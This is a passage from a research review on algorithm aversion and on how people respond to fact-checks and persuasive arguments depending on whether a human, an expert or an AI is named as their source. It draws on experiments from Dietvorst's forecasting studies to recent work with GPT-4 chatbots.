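In each of five experiments of this kind, with 2,367 people in total, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans'. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, which involved ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model beat the human, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Those who had seen it win chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model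 was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity about one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Seeing the model perform lowered the expected number to 15, which was still far too high. People also overestimated themselves, and making their own forecasts halved the number of states they expected to get right, from about 17 to 8. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's was still a mistake, because the model remained the better bet. The shift away from the model was modest, though. Among people in that experiment who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

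Participants in these experiments learned the true answer after each forecast, but readers of a disputed fact-check usually don't. They may therefore think a checker has made an error when it hasn't.

### A small amount of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could correct it. Participants predicted how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, knowing that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to ten percentiles.

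The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% for up to five and 68% for up to two. On average, those allowed ten percentiles moved the forecasts by only five, and those allowed two moved them by 1.3. People who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them relied on the model.

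More freedom to change the model's forecasts could cancel the benefit. In the airline task, some people could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. This made the model popular, with 77% choosing it, but the group as a whole did no better than people who couldn't change any forecasts. Some of those who chose the model made large changes to its forecasts, and those who rejected it forecast badly.

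A two-percentile adjustment has no obvious equivalent in fact-checking. Letting a reader soften "false" to "mostly false" comes close, and perhaps so does letting the reader ask follow-up questions, although that gives control over the conversation and not the verdict. A more basic difference is that a reader who can edit a contested verdict has a reason to use the edit to protect a cherished belief, which participants in these experiments lacked because they didn't care how a particular student had done in maths.

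### The opposite preference

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something slightly different. They had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. The weight of advice is how far people move towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 60 and settles on 50. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People generally do best by moving halfway toward advice from one other person picked at random, but they typically move only 30–35% of the way.

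In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the advice came from other people, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. Further experiments made the same comparison with forecasts of pop songs' chart positions and predictions of how attracted one stranger would be to another.

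| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who on average wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

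The contradiction with the 2015 paper is smaller than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen the algorithm perform also either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. The two teams also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any feedback, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own opinion.

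Experts had plenty of that confidence. In the last main experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public forecast events such as Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

"Appreciation" also overstates how much the public relied on algorithmic advice. In a follow-up, one group received advice from a single random person, and another received advice from an algorithm that pooled 314 people's estimates. Participants should have given the pooled advice a weight close to 1, but they gave it 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's advice.

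Weight of advice can also describe reactions to a fact-check if readers state their belief as a percentage. In the earlier example, a listener who was 80% sure of a claim and fully trusted the checker dropped to 31% on hearing "false". If "false" counts as advice of 0%, the weight is 49/80, or about 0.61. The listener who was unsure about the checker dropped only to 70%, a weight of about 0.13. Both listeners reasoned correctly, so a low weight does not by itself show prejudice against the checker.

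The measure is less useful for detecting backlash because Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of recording any weight below zero as zero. A reader who responded to a "false" verdict by raising their belief in the claim from 80% to 90% would look the same in the data as one whose belief didn't change. Missing that difference hardly matters in a study of song rankings, but it would matter in a study of vaccine claims.

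### What the meta-analyses found

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI for a task only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, meaning attention to someone's particular circumstances.

To test this, coders rated the tasks in the studies on both questions. The results are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive values here mean a preference for AI, and negative values mean a preference for humans. Where AI seemed more capable and the task impersonal, d was 0.27. Everywhere else it was −0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for each combination after removing eight extreme results. The brackets show the range in which about 80%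 of true effects in comparable new studies should fall.

| | AI seen as more capable | AI seen as less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | −0.47 (−1.12 to 0.17) |
| Personal treatment necessary | −0.43 (−0.67 to −0.19) | −0.36 (−0.87 to 0.15) |

The averages fit the theory, but the ranges are wide. Even under conditions that favour the algorithm, a new study could easily find that people preferred the human.

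This helps to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers, but only if perceived capability changes with experience. Forecasting airline traffic is about as impersonal as a task can be, so people should favour a model for as long as they think it is better than a person. Seeing it err makes them doubt that. Both teams used the airline task, but their participants had seen different things beforehand. The coders rated only the tasks, so their ratings can't capture that difference. Moreover, in the 2015 experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human.

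A second meta-analysis looked at how consumers respond to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion (d = −0.21). In the detailed results they posted online, the average aversion shrank from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, the average was close to zero (0.02) for judgments of competence and similar beliefs, but still negative for feelings about AI (−0.17) and behavioural responses to it (−0.19). Beliefs about AI's competence seem to have improved faster than feelings towards it.

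Not all of this is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires that the algorithm do at least as well as the human. About 62% of the results came from studies whose coding gives no information on relative performance, and preferring a human there may be sensible. The effect (d) was −0.23 where the AI and the human performed equally well, and −0.11 where the AI was better, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

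Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. The promising options they list include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

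Either option might persuade people to accept a fact-checker's wrong verdicts as readily as its right ones, because popularity is weak evidence of accuracy and calling a judgment objective doesn't make it objective.

### Where fact-checking fits

Qin and colleagues pooled articles from 2000 to 2022, and none has a title that mentions fact-checking. The closest are a handful of studies on whether readers believe news stories written by software. Where fact-checking fits in Qin and colleagues' framework is therefore an educated guess, and experiments that put AI and human labels on the same claims are better evidence.

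Checking when a photograph was taken seems like a task for which people would favour AI. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for a very similar task, estimating the period of a painting. Dating a picture doesn't require understanding the person who asks. But someone who asks whether a drug is safe "for someone like me" wants an answer that takes their own body into account.

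The person who wrote the post may also see the task differently from its reader. MIT Sloan makes this point about hiring. A recruiter may regard sorting CVs as impersonal work that a machine does well, while applicants feel that their careers deserve a human reader. Likewise, someone scrolling past a label may see a routine check, but the author may feel that the checker missed a joke or the context of an argument. The framework predicts more resistance from authors, who are also the people for whom a label acts as a ruling. Consistent with this, Zehnle and colleagues found aversion of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy.

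How capable people think AI is depends on what they compare it with. Zehnle and colleagues found aversion to AI (−0.27) when studies compared it with a human expert, but none (0.01) when they compared it with a non-expert. People may therefore rate a chatbot below a professional fact-checker but about level with a stranger in the replies, who is often the realistic alternative on X.

Most of this evidence comes from forecasts and consumer services, and it mostly predates the chatbots people now use. The statistical model in the 2015 experiments produced only a number, whereas a chatbot gives reasons and answers objections. The meta-analyses provide very little evidence on the effect of this difference, because only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results involved AI that explained itself.

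What people say they prefer also differs from what they do. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about evenly when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not. People had nothing at stake in these choices, unlike in the bets in the 2015 experiments. Only 15% of the results in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis used a behavioural measure, and only 5% came from the field.

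The direction of the gap between attitudes and behaviour is also unclear. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in behaviour, although that difference could be due to chance. People who use AI also don't necessarily accept its verdicts, since some may tag Grok only in the hope of embarrassing an opponent.

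### When the topic is political

None of these experiments had people judge partisan claims, so the effect of politics has to be inferred. With a partisan claim, the reader probably already has an answer. Logg and colleagues' participants were much less drawn to the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgment, even on a question about airline passengers, where few people have convictions.

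Prior beliefs also affect what people count as a mistake. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about ten political claims. The chatbot gets nine right, but the reader wrongly rejects three of those verdicts and correctly rejects the tenth. The reader counts four mistakes when the chatbot made one. If people abandon a model after seeing it make real errors that are smaller than their own, this reader is unlikely to be more patient. A checker that abstained when unsure might avoid the one real error, but the reader would still count the three correct verdicts as mistakes.

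Morality and identity probably add to the resistance. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred human fund managers to algorithms for investments with moral undertones, and evidence that consumers who buy things to express who they are often resist automation. Political opinions tend to involve both morals and identity, but choosing an investment is quite different from reading a fact-check about one's own party.

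Machines could also have an advantage with readers who think human fact-checkers are partisan, since those readers might expect software to be fairer. The framework of capability and personal treatment doesn't obviously account for this, because a checker can be very capable and still take sides. Jackson Lu, one of the framework's creators, acknowledges in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that other considerations may matter.

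Suspicions of bias usually concern a particular product and the people behind it. Participants in the classic experiments heard only about "an algorithm" or "a statistical model", so they had no owner or owner's politics to consider. Grok's users can consider both, and the party split over its fact-checks, which did not appear with Perplexity's, is hard to explain as an attitude to machines in general.

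## Experiments on fact-check labels from people and from AI

People may react differently to Grok than to Perplexity because of who owns Grok, but the two also write different answers. An experimenter can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the message by showing everyone the same words and changing only the name attached to them.

### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students articles on four controversies of the day. One article was about whether a practicable atomic submarine could be built at the time. Some students read that it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

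The students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they didn't. But the source affected whether they changed their opinions. A net 23.0% of opinions (moves towards the article's conclusion minus moves away from it) shifted when the article was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 6.6% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. The difference was largest for submarines, at 36% and zero. The source made no clear difference to opinions on the future of cinemas, where a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine.

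Four weeks later the gap had gone. The figure for trusted sources had fallen to about 12%, and the figure for distrusted ones had risen to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered much of what they had read but no longer connected it with the distrusted source. Their significance test compared the two changes, so it is better evidence that the gap closed than that the figure for distrusted sources really rose. The main analysis used only 61 students, each of whom read four articles.

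A reader who dismisses a fact-check today might therefore give it more weight in a month. The same process would also help false claims from disreputable websites. It may not help labels much, because a label shows the checker's name every time someone sees the post. Hovland and Weiss asked for opinions without mentioning the source, and they suspected that naming it again would bring the resistance back.

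### A correction from the other side

A checker suspected of taking sides should be most convincing when its verdict goes against the side it supposedly favours. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested a version of this idea using the rumour that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved care. About 1,700 Americans took part in May 2010. Some read no news story, some read a story that repeated the rumour, and others read the same story with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, a lobby group for older people. Two other versions added a quotation rejecting the rumour, from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. All participants then said whether the reform required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with officials.

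Half of those who read no story rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's quotation. But among all participants, the three corrections worked about equally well. The Republican's advantage appeared among the 55% who passed two checks of whether they were reading carefully. Even in that group, the lead over the non-partisan correction fell just short of statistical significance, and the lead over the Democrat's correction could easily have been chance.

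The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation as a classic might suggest. Still, among careful readers, the Republican's correction worked best for Democrats as well as Republicans, which supports Berinsky's interpretation. If people were simply following their own party, Democrats should have responded more to the Democrat's correction. Berinsky also confirmed in a later survey that people considered the two quotations equally firm.

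About a week later, rejection of the rumour had dropped by roughly ten points among those who had read the Republican's correction, and the differences between the versions were no longer significant. Berinsky suspects that repeating a rumour to correct it makes the rumour more familiar, and that familiar claims feel truer. In a second experiment, people who had read the rumour without a correction were somewhat less likely to reject it if they then answered quiz questions that quoted it, although the difference was only marginally significant.

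Corrections of this kind are also rare. Berinsky examined 52 television news stories that mentioned death panels and found that only about one in ten included a correction from a Republican. An AI checker can offer a similar correction only if its audience already thinks it favors one political side.

### Labels from fact-checkers people distrust

In surveys, many Americans, especially Republicans, say they distrust professional fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested whether warning labels still influence such people by pooling 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw a mix of true and false news posts, and some saw warnings on most of the false ones. Depending on the experiment, they judged either the accuracy of each post or their willingness to share it.

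On average, the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative reductions, so if average belief in false posts were 40 on a 100-point scale, labels would lower it to about 29 for all participants and about 35 for the least trusting.

Fact-checkers' labels on headlines influence even people who distrust fact-checkers, though less than they influence others. The least trusting participants showed a little under half the average effect on belief and about two thirds of the average effect on sharing. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that Martel and Rand found no sign that labels backfired, even among the participants furthest to the political right.

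MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) gives several possible explanations for why people respond to labels from fact-checkers they distrust. Some Republicans may express distrust because their party's leaders do, without feeling it very deeply. Other people may think that fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly but judge them competently, so they could still accept every verdict. A label might also prompt people to look at a headline again and notice its faults. Finally, people may worry that sharing something with a warning will hurt their reputation. This last explanation fits sharing better than belief, and among the least trusting participants, the labels did keep more of their average effect on sharing than on belief.

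The Bayesian model of trust offers a simpler explanation, which is that someone can be very suspicious of a checker and still have reason to lower their belief a little. In the example, a listener who was 80% sure of a claim, and who thought the checker as likely to be biased as reliable, dropped to 70% on hearing "false". That is a relative fall of about an eighth, close to what Martel and Rand found among their least trusting participants, though the match is a coincidence because the example's numbers were invented. People may also be less suspicious of a particular fact-check than of fact-checkers in general. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Trump supporters gave fact-checks an average trust rating of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among Biden supporters.

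All the warnings in Martel and Rand's experiments were on false posts, so every verdict was correct. The results show that distrustful people accept some correct verdicts, but can't show how often they would accept wrong ones.

### An AI checker that rarely confirmed the truth

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These strategies made people more suspicious of both accurate and false information.

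DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and measured belief in both the true and the false ones. Some participants saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check below each one, some could click to reveal it, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, so its accuracy figures don't describe current chatbots, but the way its fact-checks failed is still instructive. ChatGPT gave the following verdicts.

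| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not improve discernment. Among people who saw all of its fact-checks, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the group without fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

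Most of that 18-point gain came from true headlines. Human fact-checks raised belief in them by 15.6 points but hardly changed belief in false headlines. With this set of headlines, a checker could therefore help most by confirming the true ones, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20. It was right about 18 false headlines, but even human fact-checks made little difference to belief in those.

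When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. This happened with four of the 20 true headlines, so it lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. When its verdict on a false headline was unsure, belief in that headline rose by 9.1 points. This happened with two of the 20 false headlines and raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell.

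ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts may have raised belief in false headlines because readers took them as a sign of truth. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true, so a reader who realised that it usually recognised false headlines would be right to make that inference, but would be misled about the other two. It isn't clear that participants reasoned this way. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise in belief for the 13 true headlines, and an effect based on two false ones could depend on something peculiar to them. Still, abstaining is not automatically a safe choice for a checker, because readers can draw conclusions from it even though it endorses nothing.

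This experiment is not good evidence that people prefer human fact-checkers. The human fact-checks contained different information from ChatGPT's, and participants knew they were fact-checks but not that people had written them. ChatGPT's low accuracy is a more obvious explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data and put it at 52%, counting "unsure" as a wrong answer.

He and colleagues, whose chatbots did improve people's judgments, suggest three reasons for the difference. DeVerna and colleagues used a general chatbot without live web search, chose headlines that varied widely in age, and showed participants screenshots instead of letting them have a conversation. Web search probably matters a lot, because a model that can't look up a recent event will often have to rate claims about it as uncertain. But better search doesn't remove the danger from mistakes, since wrong verdicts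 swayed people in both studies.

### The same verdict from a person or an AI

To test whether the word "AI" makes a difference, researchers have to keep the verdict the same and change only its stated source. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users eight posts each, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the others, the false posts carried a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in false posts, and the AI warning worked slightly better than the rest. Its advantage was clearest among people who distrusted news organisations and disappeared among those who trusted them.

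Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, asked 291 Americans how much they trusted the fact-checker itself. Participants saw posts supposedly flagged by either an AI or human fact-checkers, with a label that cited contradictory evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation. They trusted AI and human checkers about equally, but apparently for different reasons. They trusted the AI more the more they saw it as objective and precise, and less the more they saw it as lacking human judgment, and the two views roughly cancelled out. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* adds that participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at comparing evidence from several sources. Labels that cited evidence were easier to understand than those that pointed to wording, but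 also more likely to remind people that a machine lacks human judgment.

In Zhang, Fang and Pan's *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026), the 480 participants thought fact-checks attributed to AI were of lower quality than those attributed to humans. Attributing a fact-check to humans and AI working together raised its perceived quality.

University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. The experiments used posts about subjects such as climate change, vaccines and immigration. AI fact-checks generally reduced belief in false posts more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news outlet's reputation.

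Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement…*, showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts on a simulated social network. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels were the most effective at reducing reactions, reposts and comments on false posts. Labels from independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference.

| | Participants | What the researchers measured | AI compared with human fact-checkers |
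|---|---|---|---|
| Horne | 2,049 | Trust in the post, willingness to share | Slightly more effective |
| Liao and colleagues | 291 | Trust in the checker | About equal |
| Zhang, Fang and Pan | 480 | Perceived quality of the fact-check | Lower |
| Shan and colleagues | 370 | Belief in the post | More effective, mainly for progressives |
| Hegemann | 1,450 | Engagement with the post | More effective for Republicans |

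Some of these disagreements probably come from what the researchers measured. Participants rated AI checkers and their work the same as or lower than human ones, but AI labels affected their judgments of the post as much as human labels did, or more. People may rate AI fact-checks poorly and still be influenced by them, much as Martel and Rand's least trusting participants responded to labels from people they distrusted. Five experiments are too few to establish this, especially since they also differed in topics and participants.

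In Horne's experiment, trust in a post and willingness to share it had a correlation of only 0.3, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Warnings from other users lowered trust in false posts but did not significantly reduce willingness to share them. Engagement is even harder to interpret, because an angry comment counts the same as an approving one. That may be one reason why the effects in Hegemann's study were so small. Fact-check labels of all kinds lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%, or about 3% in relative terms.

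Small samples could explain other disagreements. About 145 of Liao and colleagues' participants saw each kind of checker. A simple comparison between groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, and the average preferences in the large meta-analyses of attitudes to AI were mostly smaller than that. Liao and colleagues' "about equal" result is therefore compatible with a modest preference either way. Shan and colleagues' political comparison used even smaller groups, with roughly 90 progressives and 90 conservatives in each experiment if the two were equally numerous. Finding a clear effect in one group of that size and an unclear one in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. Horne's sample was much larger but included only 418 conservatives, spread over five groups, and political leaning did not reliably change the results.

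Topic may be the main reason Shan and colleagues' results conflict with Hegemann's. A Republican who sees a pro-Trump post has reason to suspect human fact-checkers of bias, and AI may seem more neutral by comparison. Hegemann suggests this explanation, and it fits Horne's finding about people who distrust news organisations. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, participants also saw whether a story came from a reputable outlet, so they had another basis for judging it. Attitudes may also have changed over time. Shan and colleagues used news from 2020 and 2022, and Hegemann points to a 2020 experiment in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

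### When people already have a view

Most of these experiments used many posts, and participants may have had no firm opinion about some of them. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) used a single claim on a subject that divides Americans. In two studies, 1,372 people read that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. The claim was false, but it fit the views of people who support gun control. An AI fact-checker then reported that gun ownership had not changed over the period.

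In the first study, about 300 people guessed beforehand how accurate the checker would be. Their guesses averaged 70% and ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, supporters of gun control still believed the claim more than opponents did. People who trusted AI more were not significantly less likely to keep believing the claim.

In the second study, 1,072 people were told that the checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. The higher figure reduced belief in the claim and weakened the correlation between people's views on guns and their belief afterwards. That correlation was 0.34 among people told 67% and 0.23 among those told 97%. It was 0.44 among about 1,500 people who saw no correction in the same laboratory's earlier studies. Comparisons with that group are less secure because people were not randomly assigned to the earlier studies or the new one.

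Some of the remaining connection, which Amaddio and colleagues describe as bias, would exist even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose a supporter of gun control starts out 80% sure of the claim and an opponent starts at 30%. If a checker is right 67% of the time for both true and false claims, a "false" verdict should bring them to about 66% and 17%, almost as far apart as they began. A checker that is right 97% of the time should bring them to about 11% and 1%, a much smaller gap. The experiment found a change in the same direction, though apparently a smaller one.

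Participants also judged the checker by its verdict. In the first study, conservatives and opponents of gun control expected it to be less accurate before they saw the correction. In the second, the checker rejected a claim that suited the other side, and these groups then rated it as more reliable than liberals and supporters of gun control did. The Bayesian model predicts this pattern when people know little about a checker but think they know a lot about the subject. Amaddio and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, along with a simple wish to discredit unwelcome news.

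The studies didn't include a human fact-checker, so they can't show whether people would have resisted one less. They suggest that advertising a checker's accuracy has a limited effect. Raising the stated accuracy from 67% to 97% increased the checker's average reliability rating only from 4.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Some participants probably didn't believe the 97% figure, and they couldn't check it.

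## Experiments on chatbots that argue for a verdict

A chatbot can argue for its verdict as well as state how accurate it is, and a good enough argument might persuade people regardless of who makes it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had used evidence that was too generic. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a standard rebuttal won't address the particular details that convinced them. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs instead by the needs they meet, such as a desire for control, which implies that evidence should hardly affect believers.

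In two studies, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes discussing the theory with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of it. Others discussed a neutral topic with it, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

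Belief fell by 21% in the first study and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% among people who had the neutral chat. In the first study, belief measured ten days and two months later had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. By contrast, Berinsky's correction of the death panel rumour lost much of its effect within about a week.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly reduce their belief, which is a good sign that its effect differs between real and false conspiracies. But these participants made up only 1.2% of the total, so the estimate is very imprecise.

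The conversations had a larger effect on people who trusted AI and institutions more. Among people with minimal trust in AI, the typical estimated effect was still about ten points. Trust in the speaker may explain the difference, but people who trust AI may also be easier to persuade for other reasons.

The same three researchers then tested which part of the conversation reduced belief. In *Just the facts* (2025), 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew beforehand that it aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers instructed it to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

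The facts were necessary, but the speaker may still matter. Few people can check a chatbot's facts during a conversation. If it says that a document behind the theory is a known forgery, someone who suspects it of lying has little more reason to believe that claim than to believe the verdict. *Just the facts* mostly varied what the chatbot said. To test whether the speaker matters, an experiment would need to keep the chatbot the same and change who people think they are talking to.

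### Changing who seems to be speaking

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to name either a conspiracy theory or another view that most experts reject, and GPT-4o then argued against it. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, while others read that they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other views, and the drops did not differ significantly between the two labels.

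A statistical comparison favoured a model that ignored both the label and the chatbot's tone by about 518,000 to one. Some of that ratio comes from dropping six terms at once, so it overstates the evidence about the label alone. People also may not have believed the label. Of those whose speaker was labelled an expert, 45% later described the speaker in a way that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

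Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) added a third kind of speaker in *Artificial Influence?*. They studied 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those who had a conversation about their belief all talked to GPT-4o, but they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or another survey participant who disagreed with them. Certainty fell in all three cases, and 29% switched to the accurate view. The expert label reduced certainty more than the participant label did, but the ChatGPT label did not reduce it significantly more than the participant label.

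This contradicts Boissin and colleagues less than it seems to, because they compared an AI with an expert but not with a layperson. An AI could fall between an expert and a layperson without differing detectably from either. People who saw AI as more objective were no more responsive to the ChatGPT label. Goel (2025) concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the strength of the content may matter more than who presents it, but warns that AI's influence could weaken if public trust in it declines.

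One experiment suggests that people may be less persuaded by a chatbot's messages when they are labelled as AI, at least on health. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and 554 remained in the final sample. Belief in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among those who debated it with a chatbot labelled as AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were writing to a human, such as a journalist or a social worker in training. The same model, with the same instructions, wrote the messages in both groups.

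Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to help, because people might see a machine as impartial. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw the speaker as neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made the speaker seem neutral. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those told so, and the people who remained may have been unusually trusting.

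Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may care more about the source when their own health is involved, and they may have grown warier of chatbots between the two studies. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Telling people that the chatbot is against them

People who are told only that a speaker is an AI learn little about whose side it is on. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of more specific information about this. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief they held about the economy with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They counted a belief as mistaken if it went against the consensus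 among academic economists, and they instructed the model to argue for that consensus without inventing evidence. Some of the beliefs weren't purely factual, such as the belief that the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must.

Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no warning, and a quarter read that AI systems can have biases despite efforts to reduce them. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. The final quarter read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned about Altman's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The facts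 about Altman were true and the photographs were real.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one about Altman. These warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%, though the true figure for the Altman warning could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The general warning made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.03 points in the regression results of the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

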